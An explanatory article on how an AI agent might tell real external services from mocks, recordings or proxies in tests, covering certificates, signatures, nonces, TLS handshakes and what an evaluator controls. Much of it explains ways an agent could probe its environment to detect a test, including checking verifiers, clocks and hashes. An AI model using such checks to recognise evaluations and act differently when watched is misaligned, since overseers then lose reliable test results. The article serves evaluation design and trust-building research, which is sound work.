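# Judging whether an AI agent's external services are genuine: certificates, signatures, block hashes and timestamps

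## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as send mail, query databases and move money. Companies and researchers test these agents, and many of the tests replace the outside services that the agent calls with imitations. Judging whether a service is genuine means working out what produced the data it returns. Some of this data carries cryptographic authentication. Web servers present certificates, some services sign their responses, blockchains publish block hashes, and timestamp authorities sign statements of the time. This evidence is much harder to fabricate than a plausible-looking page, but agents can easily infer too much from it, as they did in several incidents in 2026.

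Take an agent whose job is to refund a customer. It sends a payment service a request for 40 euros, and half a second later it has a refund number, a status of "succeeded" and a time. Everything about the answer looks right. Four different set-ups could have produced it:

- The payment company's own servers answered, over an ordinary internet connection.
- A mock service answered. This is a program, written for a test, that imitates the payment company's interface, and it made up the refund number.
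- The answer is a recording. Somebody sent the same request to the real service last month and saved the response, and the harness (the software that passes the agent's tool calls out and the results back) found it and returned it. Engineers call this record and replay.
- The payment company answered, but through a live proxy, or relay: a machine that passed the request on to the real service during the session and passed the answer back.

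In a test, the evaluator picks among these. The evaluator is whoever sets up and runs the test and controls the machines the agent runs on. This control makes the question hard, because the agent sees only what the evaluator's software gives it.

### Why an evaluator would choose one over another

Using the real service is the most realistic choice, and this affects results. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve agents, notes that early benchmarks such as WebArena scored agents on simulated, replicated or recorded websites. It reports that when later benchmarks moved the tasks to live sites, agents completed far fewer of them than the earlier results suggested. But a failure on a live site can reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limits. *WebPageBench* (2026) points to three other problems: changing content, defences against bots, and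 the need for a second model to judge the outcome. Mistakes can also cost people real money, as when an agent botches a refund on a live payment service.

For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built mocks, or imitations, of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage, because errors on the live services can be irreversible and runs on them are hard to reproduce. An evaluator can restore a mock's database to a saved state before every task. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gives other reasons for using mocks: real services require time-consuming account authentication, limit simultaneous use and change their interfaces.

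*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a good current example of the practice. Of its 300 tasks, 191 call one or more of 19 mocked services, which include mail, a helpdesk, a customer database, inventory and finance. Each run starts a fresh container for the agent and launches the mocks outside it, so the agent can reach them only through designated tools. Every mock logs each request it receives, with its parameters, and the graders use that log instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. An outsider could not inspect a real payment company's requests this way. Rules in 86 of the tasks forbid particular actions, such as emailing a recipient whom the task never authorised, and a single match in the tool calls or the log sets the safety score to zero. The evaluator can also make the mocks misbehave on demand. In one experiment, each call had a set probability, up to 0.6,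 of meeting a "too many requests" error, a server error or a delay of two to four seconds. Errors and delays might therefore seem realistic to an agent, but they are not evidence that a service is real.

Li and colleagues tested how closely their mocks matched real services by comparing them with requests and responses captured from real accounts, and found 11 recurring classes of bug and 65 quirks of the real interfaces. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), a language model plays the backend tool, so nobody has to write the mock's logic. The model is instructed to return realistic results that fit the scenario and to perform no real external action. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that a mock with the same endpoints, parameters and response structure is a sufficient proxy for the real service, but acknowledges two main gaps, interfaces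 that change over time and the complexity of authentication. This seems fair for measuring tool use, but an agent trying to tell a mock from the real service has little besides authentication to go on. *ClawEnvKit* is also referring to the logins and keys by which an agent proves its identity to a service, whereas the agent with the refund needs the service to prove its identity to the agent.

Recordings are easy to replay, give repeatable results, and contain data that really came from the service. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a mode that feeds a new model the stored tool outputs of a past production investigation, with no live calls. Re-running the same plan on live systems gives different results because those systems have changed since. But agents don't always make the same calls in the same order as the recorded run. In an example from *Agentic Behavior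 Engineering* (2026), an agent makes two harmless reads in the opposite order, and a recording that plays back in fixed order returns the wrong payload. Matching responses to the content of the request fixes this, but it doesn't help when the agent makes a call that nobody recorded. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that the evaluator needs an explicit rule for such calls. A recording therefore cannot easily answer a request that nobody could have anticipated, and the nonce, described below, uses this to test whether a service is genuine.

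A live proxy lets the evaluator use the real service while controlling the agent's traffic to it. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to 153 everyday tasks, such as purchases, bookings and job applications, on 144 live websites. For each task, a human annotator first identified the one request that would commit the order or send the application. During the agent's run, software in and around the browser captures that request and blocks it before it reaches the site, but lets page loads, searches and logins through. This interceptor is not a separate machine on the network, but it occupies the same place between agent and service. It blocked the right request in every human reference run. Zhang and colleagues claim no general guarantee from this, and they left out tasks whose side effects a single block could not contain.

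### Hash, signature, authentication code, nonce

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 64 beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who keeps a receipt's hash can therefore check later whether the receipt has changed. The hash doesn't show who wrote the receipt, because anyone can compute it.

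A public-key signature is evidence of who produced a message. The payment company generates a matching pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. It uses the private key to sign the message "refund 8812, 40 euros, succeeded". Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but making one requires the private key. If someone changes 40 to 400, the check fails. A successful check shows that a holder of the private key signed that message at some time. Certificates are needed to establish that the public key belongs to the payment company.

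A shared-secret authentication code does a similar job, but the company and its client both hold the same secret key. The company hashes the message together with the secret and sends the result with the message. The client repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. Anyone who can check such a code can therefore also produce one. This matters a great deal in tests, because an evaluator who opened the account with the payment company has the secret and can attach a valid code to any made-up message.

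A nonce is a fresh value that one side sends as a challenge so that the other cannot reply with an old answer. The definitions in *nonce*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, range from a value that occurs only once to a random value that exposes replayed data. NIST also notes there that a nonce need not be unpredictable, but the agent's nonce has to be random. A counter never repeats, yet somebody could collect signed answers to its next thousand values in advance. Suppose the agent puts 128 random bits into its request and the service signs an answer that contains them. An evaluator with a billion recorded answers then has a chance of about 3 in 10³⁰ of holding one that fits. A signed answer containing the agent's nonce therefore has freshness, meaning that the service produced it during the present session. NIST's *Challenge-Response Protocol* describes two ways to build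 the answer: hashing the challenge with a shared secret, or applying a private key to it. Only the private key helps against an evaluator who knows the shared secret.

### Forge, replay, relay

Forging means producing data that passes the check but did not come from the genuine source, which is what a mock has to do. Replaying means presenting genuine data again later, as a recording does. Relaying means passing on genuine data while the genuine source is answering, as a live proxy does.

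Protection against one of these attacks does not carry over to the others. An unforgeable signature on last month's refund is still valid today, so an attacker can replay it unless something in the signed data ties it to the current session. A nonce, a random value chosen by the agent, provides that tie but does not prevent relay. The proxy can forward the nonce to the payment company, which signs an answer containing it, and then pass that answer back to the agent. Every check correctly passes, but the agent learns only that the payment company is answering now, not what sits between them.

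A party in the middle can also interfere with the traffic it carries. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for writers of internet standards, lists message insertion, deletion and modification among the active attacks, along with replay and man-in-the-middle attacks. In agent tests the usual forms are altering, blocking and delaying. *SusBench* (2025) alters real web pages by inserting manipulative design elements with a browser extension, to measure whether agents fall for them. Zhang and colleagues' interceptor is an example of blocking. Delaying takes the least effort, since a proxy only has to hold the refund confirmation for an hour.

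Cryptography is better at exposing altered responses than blocked ones. A signature exposes an alteration if it covers the altered part and the agent checks the content it actually received. In the *SusBench* set-up, the extension changes the page inside the browser, after it has arrived over the encrypted connection, so the site's certificate remains valid. If a response is blocked, the agent has no signature to check and may be unable to tell the blocking from a network fault.

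### Three questions, not one

There are three separate questions: whether the service is genuine, whether actions on it have real effects, and whether the agent is in deployment, meaning that real users are using the model for real work, or in a test. Each step in the following inference can fail: the certificate is real, so the service is real, so the money is real, so there must be a real customer.

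The study by Zhang and colleagues was a test that used genuine websites, though the final orders had no effect. Without the interceptor, the orders would have been real, but the study would still have been a test. Payment companies also run test modes, in which their own servers return authentic responses about simulated payments. Nor does an imitation service show that an agent is being tested or that its actions are harmless. A programmer who asks an agent to write and try out a payment integration will probably have it run against a mock, which is ordinary deployment with an imitation service. A phishing page is also an imitation, but entering a card number there does real harm.

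So a certificate, signature, block hash or timestamp has to be judged separately on each of the three questions, because even strong evidence that the service is genuine can't make up for a lack of evidence about effects or deployment. Mistaking a real payment service for a mock is also worse than the reverse, because the agent then moves somebody's money, whereas mistaking a mock for a real service only makes it a little more careful than necessary. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models accordingly calls it prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real, whether or not the model suspects a test.

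### Why this bears on trust

Evaluators often have good reason to want a test that the agent cannot recognise, because a model that shows evaluation awareness (the belief, right or wrong, that it is in a test) may behave differently from how it would in deployment. Interest in giving models evidence they can rely on comes largely from people who want to make agreements with AI systems. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden notes that humans have a lot of control over what these systems see and remember, and habitually try them out on made-up scenarios, so it is reasonable for the systems to be distrustful. If a company offers to pay a model for evidence of its own misalignment, the model might worry that the offer is another experiment and that the payment will never come. Anthropic acknowledges a tension between being honest with Claude and needing to use artificial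 scenarios, and hopes to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts".

Finnveden's main remedies are promises, including one that the AI company will never lie when a fixed string of text is present. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this into a policy with logs, a compliance officer and quarterly public reports. The policy works only if the model believes that it exists and that the company follows it. Forethought admits that a company could fake the records, but replies that advanced models may be able to tell real internet discussions from synthetic ones, or may think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake them. That is plausible, but it is a guess about the model's abilities and the company's motives. Evidence that is hard to fabricate would be a firmer basis for trust. If only the payment company can produce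 a certain signature, a model that verifies it does not have to rely on the evaluator's claim that the payment company confirmed the payment.

In the Redwood Research post, Finnveden considers a scheme of this kind, in which the model knows a public key and trusts only someone who can prove they hold the matching private key. He doubts that it gains much. He knows of no way for a language model to verify this in its own forward pass, the computation that produces its next piece of text. The model would have to call an external tool, and he guesses that keeping the tool free of tampering is about as easy as filtering a fixed string out of users' messages. His objection also applies beyond honesty strings, because an agent that checks the payment company's signature with the evaluator's software, on the evaluator's machine, must still trust the evaluator that the check took place.

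## First step: establish who controls the check

The agent has to trust the evaluator about the result of a check because a language model only receives text. A program does the calculation, and the harness copies its output, such as "verification OK", into the model's context. Anyone who can write to that context could have typed the same words, so they are not cryptographic evidence, even if the signature is valid.

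Ordinary benchmarks also use simulated tools. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) offered models many tools, including one that computes hashes, and simulated every tool's responses on the local machine. They did this to study when models call tools, not to deceive them. But the hardest hash tasks use custom algorithms that no model can have seen in training, so a model can't tell their output from a random string.

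### What the evaluator controls

The result of a check on the agent's machine depends on the verifying program, the trust store, the clock, name resolution and the text that the harness returns, all of which the evaluator controls.

Replacing the verifying program is easy. A one-line script can take the place of the usual command and print "OK" whatever its input.

Even a program that checks certificates correctly relies on the trust store, a locally configured list of the certificate authorities that the machine accepts. Some machines do not yet recognise certain new authorities, so Certify The Web, which makes certificate software, documents how to add one by hand on Windows by importing its root certificate into the machine's store of trusted roots and rebooting. An evaluator can add their own authority in the same way, and programs that use the store will then accept any certificate it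 issues.

Certificates and signed statements carry dates, which programs compare with the machine's clock. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, used to issue server certificates under an intermediate certificate called R3, which expired on 15 September 2025. A program run today rejects R3 as expired but accepts it if the evaluator sets the clock to August 2025. Likewise, a refund signed a month ago looks a few seconds old on a machine whose clock is a month behind.

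To reach a service, the machine first looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains, DNS offers little protection against forged answers, so an evaluator can point the payment company's name at a mock. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures, but the resolver, the program that does the look-up, checks them starting from a root key in its own configuration. In one common resolver, that key is in a file called bind.keys, according to ICANN, which coordinates the system. Whoever runs the resolver can replace the key or switch the checking off.

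Finally, the evaluator can change only the text the model receives, replacing "FAILED" with "OK". Control of this text would be enough by itself. The other four are useful because they make programs that work correctly produce the false result, so nobody has to edit each program's output.

### A check in the agent's sandbox

Most agents will run the check in their sandbox, the closed-off environment where the harness executes their commands. An agent that thinks the installed verifier may have been tampered with can write its own. It still has to assume that the operating system runs that code as written and that the harness returns the real output.

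The agent can test part of this assumption. If it changes one digit of the signature and the verifier still prints "OK", the verifier is worthless. The agent can also request a hash it already knows. Sun and colleagues note that a model might have memorised the hash of a common string such as "hello" under MD5, an older hash function. These tests only cover the inputs the agent tries, so a harness could still run the test commands correctly and fake the result of the check the agent needs.

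### A check in the model's own reasoning

The model could instead do the calculation itself, writing out each step. Finnveden's doubt was about a single forward pass, but written reasoning gives the model as many passes as it has room for.

A Bitcoin block header, an 80-byte summary of a block, is the best candidate. Checking it means hashing it twice with SHA-256 and seeing whether the result is small enough, which requires no key. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so the first hash needs two compression steps to cover the 80 bytes and padding. The second hash takes only the 32-byte result of the first, so it needs one more. Each step has 64 rounds, for a total of 192.

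In *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper*, Shirriff (2014) did one round by hand in 16 minutes and 45 seconds. At that rate, 192 rounds would take almost 54 hours, or two and a quarter days of continuous work. His own figure is 1.49 days, because a miner can reuse the result of the first compression step and do only 128 rounds. The real total would be higher, because he timed the first round, which uses a piece of the header as it stands, and in three quarters of the rounds the corresponding piece has to be computed from earlier ones.

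Including those extra pieces, computing the hash takes 1,800 additions of 32-bit numbers and about 1,050 operations that rotate and combine strings of bits. A model that wrote every intermediate result in binary would produce about 155,000 digits, which is a lot of reasoning but not impossible. Accuracy is harder, because one wrong bit scrambles everything after it. An even chance of a correct hash requires an error rate of about one per 4,100 operations. At one error per thousand, the model succeeds 6% of the time.

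In 2014, according to Shirriff, only one hash in 1.4 × 10²⁰ was small enough to be valid, so an arithmetic error will make a valid header look invalid but will practically never make an invalid one look valid. The greater danger is that a model will write down the expected leading zeros without computing the hash.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a model computes SHA-256 correctly without tools. In the closest study, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, work through the 64 rounds of MD5. Exact tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. When one company served the model, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes were correct. Another 71 runs never produced one, although some of those were development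 runs that Pai and Xian had aborted. When a second company served the model, two runs finished, and both produced wrong hashes.

Most of the failures were bookkeeping errors. The model put the four numbers back in the wrong order or stopped early, and in seven long runs it jumped from round 39 to round 48. In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which did each operation three times and took a majority vote. They report that the pair could compute the hash without a calculator. Hashing a Bitcoin header takes three times as many rounds and means carrying eight numbers instead of four. A stronger model could probably manage it sometimes, but an agent shouldn't risk anyone's money on the result.

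Checking a signature by hand isn't feasible. The common elliptic-curve signatures use 256-bit numbers, which have up to 78 decimal digits. A straightforward verification takes about 250 doublings and 190 additions of points on the curve. Each doubling takes roughly eight multiplications and each addition roughly eleven, for a total of somewhat over 4,000. Each multiplication takes about 6,000 single-digit products, and reducing the result modulo a prime takes about as many again, which brings the total to around 50 million. A person doing one every second without a break would need more than a year and a half, over 250 times as long as the header takes at Shirriff's pace. Better methods would cut this several times over, but it would still take too long. RSA, an older kind of signature, usually needs only 17 multiplications to verify, but with a 2,048-bit key the numbers have 617 digits,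 so the total is still about 13 million single-digit products.

The measurements of long multiplication are far from what this would require:

- *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) puts five-digit multiplication beyond frontier models that may not write out their reasoning.
- In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight-digit numbers, and every model failed at 15 digits.
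- *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives GPT-5 97.8% on multiplication with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning, but only the first 15 significant digits had to be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 42.2% with maximal reasoning.
- *Sketchpad* (2026) compares models on sums of up to 1,000 digits, but on products only of numbers up to 20 digits.

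These tests differ in models, prompts and scoring, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Models have also improved quickly, and those that miscalculated 44² mod 187 (it is 66) in *AICrypto* (2025) are now well out of date. But a signature check requires thousands of 78-digit products in a row with every digit correct, and better arithmetic does not shorten a calculation that takes 50 million steps.

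A model can share the work with a tool by asking it to print the state after each of the 192 rounds of the header calculation, then checking a few rounds itself. But a dishonest tool needs to falsify only one round. The rounds can be run backwards, so the tool can start from the hash it wants, work back, and join this to the honest calculation at a single point. A model that checks 20 rounds at random has about a 10% chance of checking the false one.

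A model that does the check in its own reasoning still depends on the harness, because it has to assume that it wrote what appears as its earlier work. Sun and colleagues placed sentences such as "I need to use a tool for this question" at the start of a model's answer and let it continue from there. An evaluator with the same access could insert "the header is valid". Earlier reasoning can also go missing. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes how the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic send the model's hidden reasoning to the client program, which in a test is the harness. Pai and Xian found that when the reasoning did not come back to the model on the next turn, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 of the 196 calls.

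### A check by an outside party

Someone other than the evaluator could run the check, such as an auditor with their own computer. This keeps the evaluator's software out of the calculation, but it only works if the auditor is honest, sees the same data as the agent, and can get an unaltered answer to the agent. The evaluator can break the second condition by showing the auditor the real payment company and the agent a mock. The third condition is harder to meet because the auditor's answer reaches the agent as text through the harness. If the auditor signs the answer, the agent has to check that signature too, which again raises the problem of who controls the check.

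A shared-secret code would be more practical. With SHA-256, the standard construction needs four compression steps for a short message, or 256 rounds, a third more than hashing a block header. But the model has to hold a secret that the evaluator doesn't know, and the evaluator can read everything that enters the context through the harness, so the secret would have to be in the model's weights. Only the developer can put it there, so the scheme might work against an outside testing firm but not when the developer is the evaluator.

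Outside checks are much more useful to people than to the agent, because a reviewer who receives the raw signed response can verify it on a machine that the evaluator has never touched. This requires the evaluator to keep the response with its certificates and signatures. If the log contains only "verification OK", the reviewer, like the agent, can't check the response independently.

### Keys remembered from training

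Everything the model knows about the service comes through the harness, except what it learned in training. Public keys and their fingerprints (short hashes that identify them) appear in documentation and source code all over the web, and a model may remember some of them. It can compare a remembered fingerprint with the one it sees without doing any arithmetic.

A match with a remembered value is weak evidence, because the genuine certificate is public and an evaluator can show it. The evaluator lacks the private key, but detecting that requires checking a signature, with all the work described above. The remembered value also has to be long enough. DNSSEC operators refer to the root key by a "key tag", such as 20326. A key tag has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone can generate keys until one has the right tag.

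A mismatch is less informative because keys change. The root key with tag 20326 signed the top level of DNS from October 2018 until 11 October 2026, when a key with tag 38696 replaced it. IANA, the body that manages the root key, lists the dates in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. It generated the new key in April 2024, first published it in DNS in January 2025, and plans to revoke the old one in January 2027. It aims to change keys about every three years from now on. A model whose training data ends in 2023 was trained on the old key but not the new one, so genuine data would produce a mismatch.

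Resolvers cope with this because they run continuously. According to Hackaday, a resolver accepts a new root key only if the old one has signed it and the resolver has then observed it for at least 30 days. A model with fixed weights can't observe anything for 30 days. It could request the old key's signature on the new one, but it would then have to verify that signature. Software that models write can have the same problem. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) expected most people not to notice the changeover unless AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

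Knowledge of web certificates goes out of date faster. Let's Encrypt has retired the ten intermediates, R10 to R14 and E5 to E9, that a model trained in 2025 might recall. Its current ones have names like YR1 and YE1 and lead up to new roots generated in September 2025. A model that has never heard of YR1 could easily think the name was made up. Fingerprints of individual servers are hardly worth remembering, since Let's Encrypt is cutting the lifetime of its certificates to 45 days over two years. Roots last longest. The main Let's Encrypt root dates from 2015 and should be trusted until about 2030, though the organisations that maintain trust stores can drop a root early or keep it longer.

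### What a controlled check is still worth

An evaluator who controls the machine can make a check produce any result. The usual argument for checking anyway is that a false result has to agree with everything else the agent can inspect, and keeping it consistent takes effort. Suppose the evaluator sets the clock back a month so that an old signed refund looks new. The agent can compare the clock with the dates in other web services' responses, or with the release dates of newly installed software, so the evaluator has to set those back a month too.

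Contradictions like these do expose crude imitations. If a language model is simulating the tools, as in the customer-support tests mentioned earlier, the agent can request the hash of the same random string from two different programs. A real computer returns the same 64 digits both times, while a language model would probably make up two different answers.

But the reply has limits, because consistency is often easy to achieve. Adding one authority to the trust store changes the result in every program that uses the store, and the programs then agree with each other because they are all working correctly. A sandbox with no internet access contains few outside dates that could contradict the clock. The evaluator can also read the logs to see which checks the agent tried and fix any contradiction before the next run, whereas the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last.

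The agent may also find contradictions when nobody is deceiving it, because clocks drift and machines miss updates. ICANN warned that a resolver that checks signatures but lacks the new root key would fail completely from 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, the changeover went as planned, but ICANN received reports that it had affected some systems. An agent using one of those systems would have seen genuine answers rejected.

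The value of an "OK" therefore depends on what share of imitations would also produce one. Suppose the agent thinks the payment service is equally likely to be genuine or an imitation, and that a genuine service passes the check 99% of the time. If one imitation in ten passes, an "OK" raises the probability that the service is genuine from 50% to 91%. If nine in ten pass, the probability rises only to 52%. People who build mocks to get repeatable results, as Li and colleagues did, have little reason to fake a certificate check, but an evaluator who wants a test that the agent cannot recognise has a strong reason to. So an "OK" from a check on the evaluator's own machine is fairly good evidence against a mock that wasn't built to fool the agent, but poor evidence against one that was.

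## Reading a TLS certificate chain and handshake

Suppose nobody has altered the verifying program, the trust store or the clock on the agent's machine, and the harness returns what the program prints. The agent connects to the payment company over TLS, the protocol that encrypts and authenticates web connections, and the program accepts the connection. This rules out most imitations, but only because the program checks a signature that the server makes during the connection. People tend to overlook this signature and instead look at the certificate, which anyone can copy.

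### Checking the chain

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a name. In a certificate chain, an intermediate authority signs the server's certificate, a root authority signs the intermediate's, and the client has the root in its trust store. *RFC 5280* (Cooper et al., 2008) defines the format of certificates and an algorithm for validating a chain. A thorough client makes five checks, though many programs skip the last two.

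The client first compares the name it meant to reach with the names in the certificate. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet company Cloudflare, shows one of the company's certificates, which lists cloudflare-dns.com, several IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1, and \*.cloudflare-dns.com. The asterisk stands for exactly one label, so the certificate covers a.cloudflare-dns.com but not a.b.cloudflare-dns.com. Because of this check, tampering with DNS doesn't fool an honest client. The evaluator can still point the payment company's name at a mock, but the mock needs a certificate for that name.

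Cloudflare's certificate was valid from 2 January 2025 to 21 January 2026. A client whose clock shows a time outside that period will reject it.

The client then checks the signatures. It uses the public key in the intermediate's certificate to check the signature on the server's certificate, and the root's key to check the signature on the intermediate's. At each link it also checks the dates, whether the issuer's name matches, and whether the issuer's certificate permits signing other certificates. Without that last check, anyone with an ordinary certificate for their own website could sign one for the payment company. The chain stops at the root, which the client trusts only because it is in the trust store. Servers often don't send the root, so a chain that seems to lack its last certificate is normal. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) allows this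 if clients are known to have the root already.

The fourth check is revocation. An authority can withdraw a certificate early, for example if its key is stolen, by publishing a signed list of withdrawn certificates or by answering queries about single certificates through a service called OCSP. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for public certificates, conceded in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) that these services don't adequately protect the people who rely on them, for reasons including slow responses, lost privacy and authorities' failure to revoke certificates when they should. It had already made OCSP optional in 2024. Many programs never check revocation, and others carry on when they get no answer, so an evaluator can defeat the check by blocking it. Let's Encrypt runs test websites for each of its roots, including one with a revoked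 certificate, and a client that connects to that site without an error isn't checking revocation.

The last check uses Certificate Transparency, a system in which several independent organisations keep public logs of issued certificates. Before issuing a certificate, an authority usually sends a draft to logs, each of which returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT contains the log's identity, the time in milliseconds, and a signature over the time and the certificate's contents. The authority then copies the SCTs into the final certificate. According to Cloudflare, many browsers reject certificates that don't have SCTs from at least two logs.

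An SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the log, usually within a day. The log hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until one hash remains, and signs that hash. Proving that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one takes about 30 hashes, one for each level. If the operator later removed or changed an entry, the final hash would no longer match the one it had signed. The original specification, RFC 6962, dates from 2013. RFC 9162 formally replaced it in 2021, but the public logs have kept the older timestamp format, and Rescorla still refers to RFC 6962 in the TLS standard of July 2026.

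Most programs other than browsers don't check SCTs, including the command-line tools an agent would normally use. Certificate Transparency logs are more useful to a reviewer, who can take the server certificate from a saved session and look it up in a public search service such as crt.sh. Logs accept only certificates that chain to a root on their own list, so a certificate that appears in none of them probably came from a private authority. A log entry shows that a public authority issued the certificate, but not that the server in the session had the matching private key.

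### The handshake

The handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a TLS connection, is what shows possession of the key. Rescorla specifies it in full. With details that don't matter here left out, it goes like this:

1. The client sends 32 fresh random bytes, a list of the algorithms it supports, and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own random bytes and its half of the key exchange. Both sides can now compute the same secret, and they encrypt everything that follows.
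3. The server sends its certificate chain.
4. The server hashes all the messages so far, from the client's first one to the certificate chain, and signs the result with its private key. This message is called CertificateVerify.
5. The server sends an authentication code over the same messages and the signature, using a key derived from the shared secret. The client checks both the signature and the code and replies with a code of its own.

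The key exchange lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In a toy version, both use the prime 23 and the base 5. The client picks the secret number 7 and sends 5⁷ mod 23, which is 17. The server picks 3 and sends 5³ mod 23, which is 10. The client computes 10⁷ mod 23, the server computes 17³ mod 23, and both get 14, the shared secret. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees only the two values on the line can't feasibly work out the shared secret.

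But a mock can pick a secret number too, so the exchange doesn't show who is at the other end, and the server also has to sign. With SHA-256, the signature covers 130 bytes: 64 spaces, a fixed 33-character label for a TLS 1.3 server's signature, a zero byte and the 32-byte hash of the messages. The label prevents anyone from passing off a signature made for another purpose as part of a handshake.

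Suppose an evaluator recorded a complete session with the payment company last month and wants to replay it. The evaluator ran the client that time, so they have every message in decrypted form, including the certificate chain and the CertificateVerify signature. They can answer the agent's first message, carry out a new key exchange, and send the old certificate chain under the new encryption. But they must also send a signature, and the old one covers a hash of last month's messages, which began with 32 different random bytes. The client computes the hash of today's messages, finds that the signature doesn't match, and must close the connection. The random bytes are a nonce, which every TLS client sends automatically.

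An imitation with a copied certificate gets only as far as step 4, just as the recording did. Anyone can copy a certificate, because servers send theirs to every client that connects and the logs publish them. So an agent that finds the right company name and a well-known issuer in a printed certificate, a log file or a tool's output has checked only things that any mock could display. The agent needs to know whether a client completed the handshake and accepted the result.

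It also matters which connection the client checked. An agent might run a command in its sandbox that connects to the payment company and completes a valid handshake, then send the refund through a tool that the harness runs elsewhere. An evaluator whose mocks sit behind designated tools, as in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, could let the command reach the real company and send the refund to a mock. The handshake would be genuine, but it wouldn't show whether the refund reached the real company.

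Some genuine connections have no certificate. After a full handshake, the server can give the client a ticket for a secret they share, and the client can use the ticket to reconnect. The server then proves its identity with the secret instead of sending a certificate and signature, so a missing certificate in the log of a second connection is no cause for suspicion. But an evaluator who reads the secret from the agent's machine can impersonate the server until the ticket expires. Rescorla limits these tickets to seven days. A sandbox that starts with no stored tickets has to do a full handshake first.

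The server's signature covers only the handshake. Both sides hold the keys that protect the data that follows. During the session, the client can tell that the refund confirmation came from the server, because it knows it didn't write the confirmation itself. A reviewer who receives a saved session later can check the signature on the handshake, but whoever ran the client also had the keys and could have written the confirmation. The handshake doesn't include a date either, so the signature shows only that the handshake took place after the authority issued the certificate.

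### What it would take to forge a chain

To get past an honest client, a mock needs a private key and a matching certificate for the payment company's name, issued by an authority the client trusts. The mock's operator can get these in three ways: by stealing the company's key, gaining control of its domain, or finding an authority that wrongly issues a certificate.

Stealing the key is a serious crime that few evaluators would consider for a test. But the company may not be the only one that has the key. Many websites use a content delivery network, an outside company that answers visitors from its own machines and often holds a key for the site. A successful handshake therefore shows that the server belongs to the company or to someone it has authorised, which for most purposes is the same thing.

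Certificate authorities issue a certificate to anyone who can demonstrate control of the domain, for example by putting a value chosen by the authority in the domain's DNS records. Redirecting the name on the agent's own machine won't get an attacker a certificate, because the authority looks the name up itself. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* have required authorities to confirm the result from several points on the internet since March 2025, and to check DNSSEC signatures, where a domain has them, since March 2026. To get a certificate, an outsider would have to break into the company's DNS account or divert traffic on a large scale.

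The domain's owner, however, can easily run an imitation with a valid certificate. The payment company can put a mock on its own domain to test an agent on its product, and any AI developer can do the same when testing a model on its own mail or calendar service. In these cases a valid chain doesn't distinguish the real service from an imitation. Someone who has sold a domain can also keep a working certificate for it until the certificate expires or the certificate authority revokes it.

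The third way, wrongful issuance, happened in 2011, for example, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The break-in came to light that August, when Google's Chrome warned a user in Iran about a certificate for a Google site. Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites, and DigiNotar's weren't on it. Browsers had no such list for most websites, so they would have accepted forged certificates for them without warning. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust stores, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. According to Cloudflare, the attack motivated the creation of Certificate Transparency.

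In a more recent case, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong addresses. Outsiders noticed the certificates because Fina had submitted them to the public logs. Someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two days later, when three of the certificates were still valid, Youfu Zhang described them to a public security mailing list in *Incident Report* (2025). Cloudflare misjudged two private reports before it reacted to a public one on 3 September. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

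Cloudflare runs a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates, but it missed these for a year and a half, partly because its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Transparency logs let people find a wrongly issued certificate, but until someone notices it, an honest client that trusts the authority will accept it. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, and it notes that an attacker would also have needed the private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose machines trusted Fina. Microsoft's trust store included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome didn't. Most agent sandboxes run Linux, which usually takes its list of trusted authorities from Mozilla, so they would have rejected the certificates.

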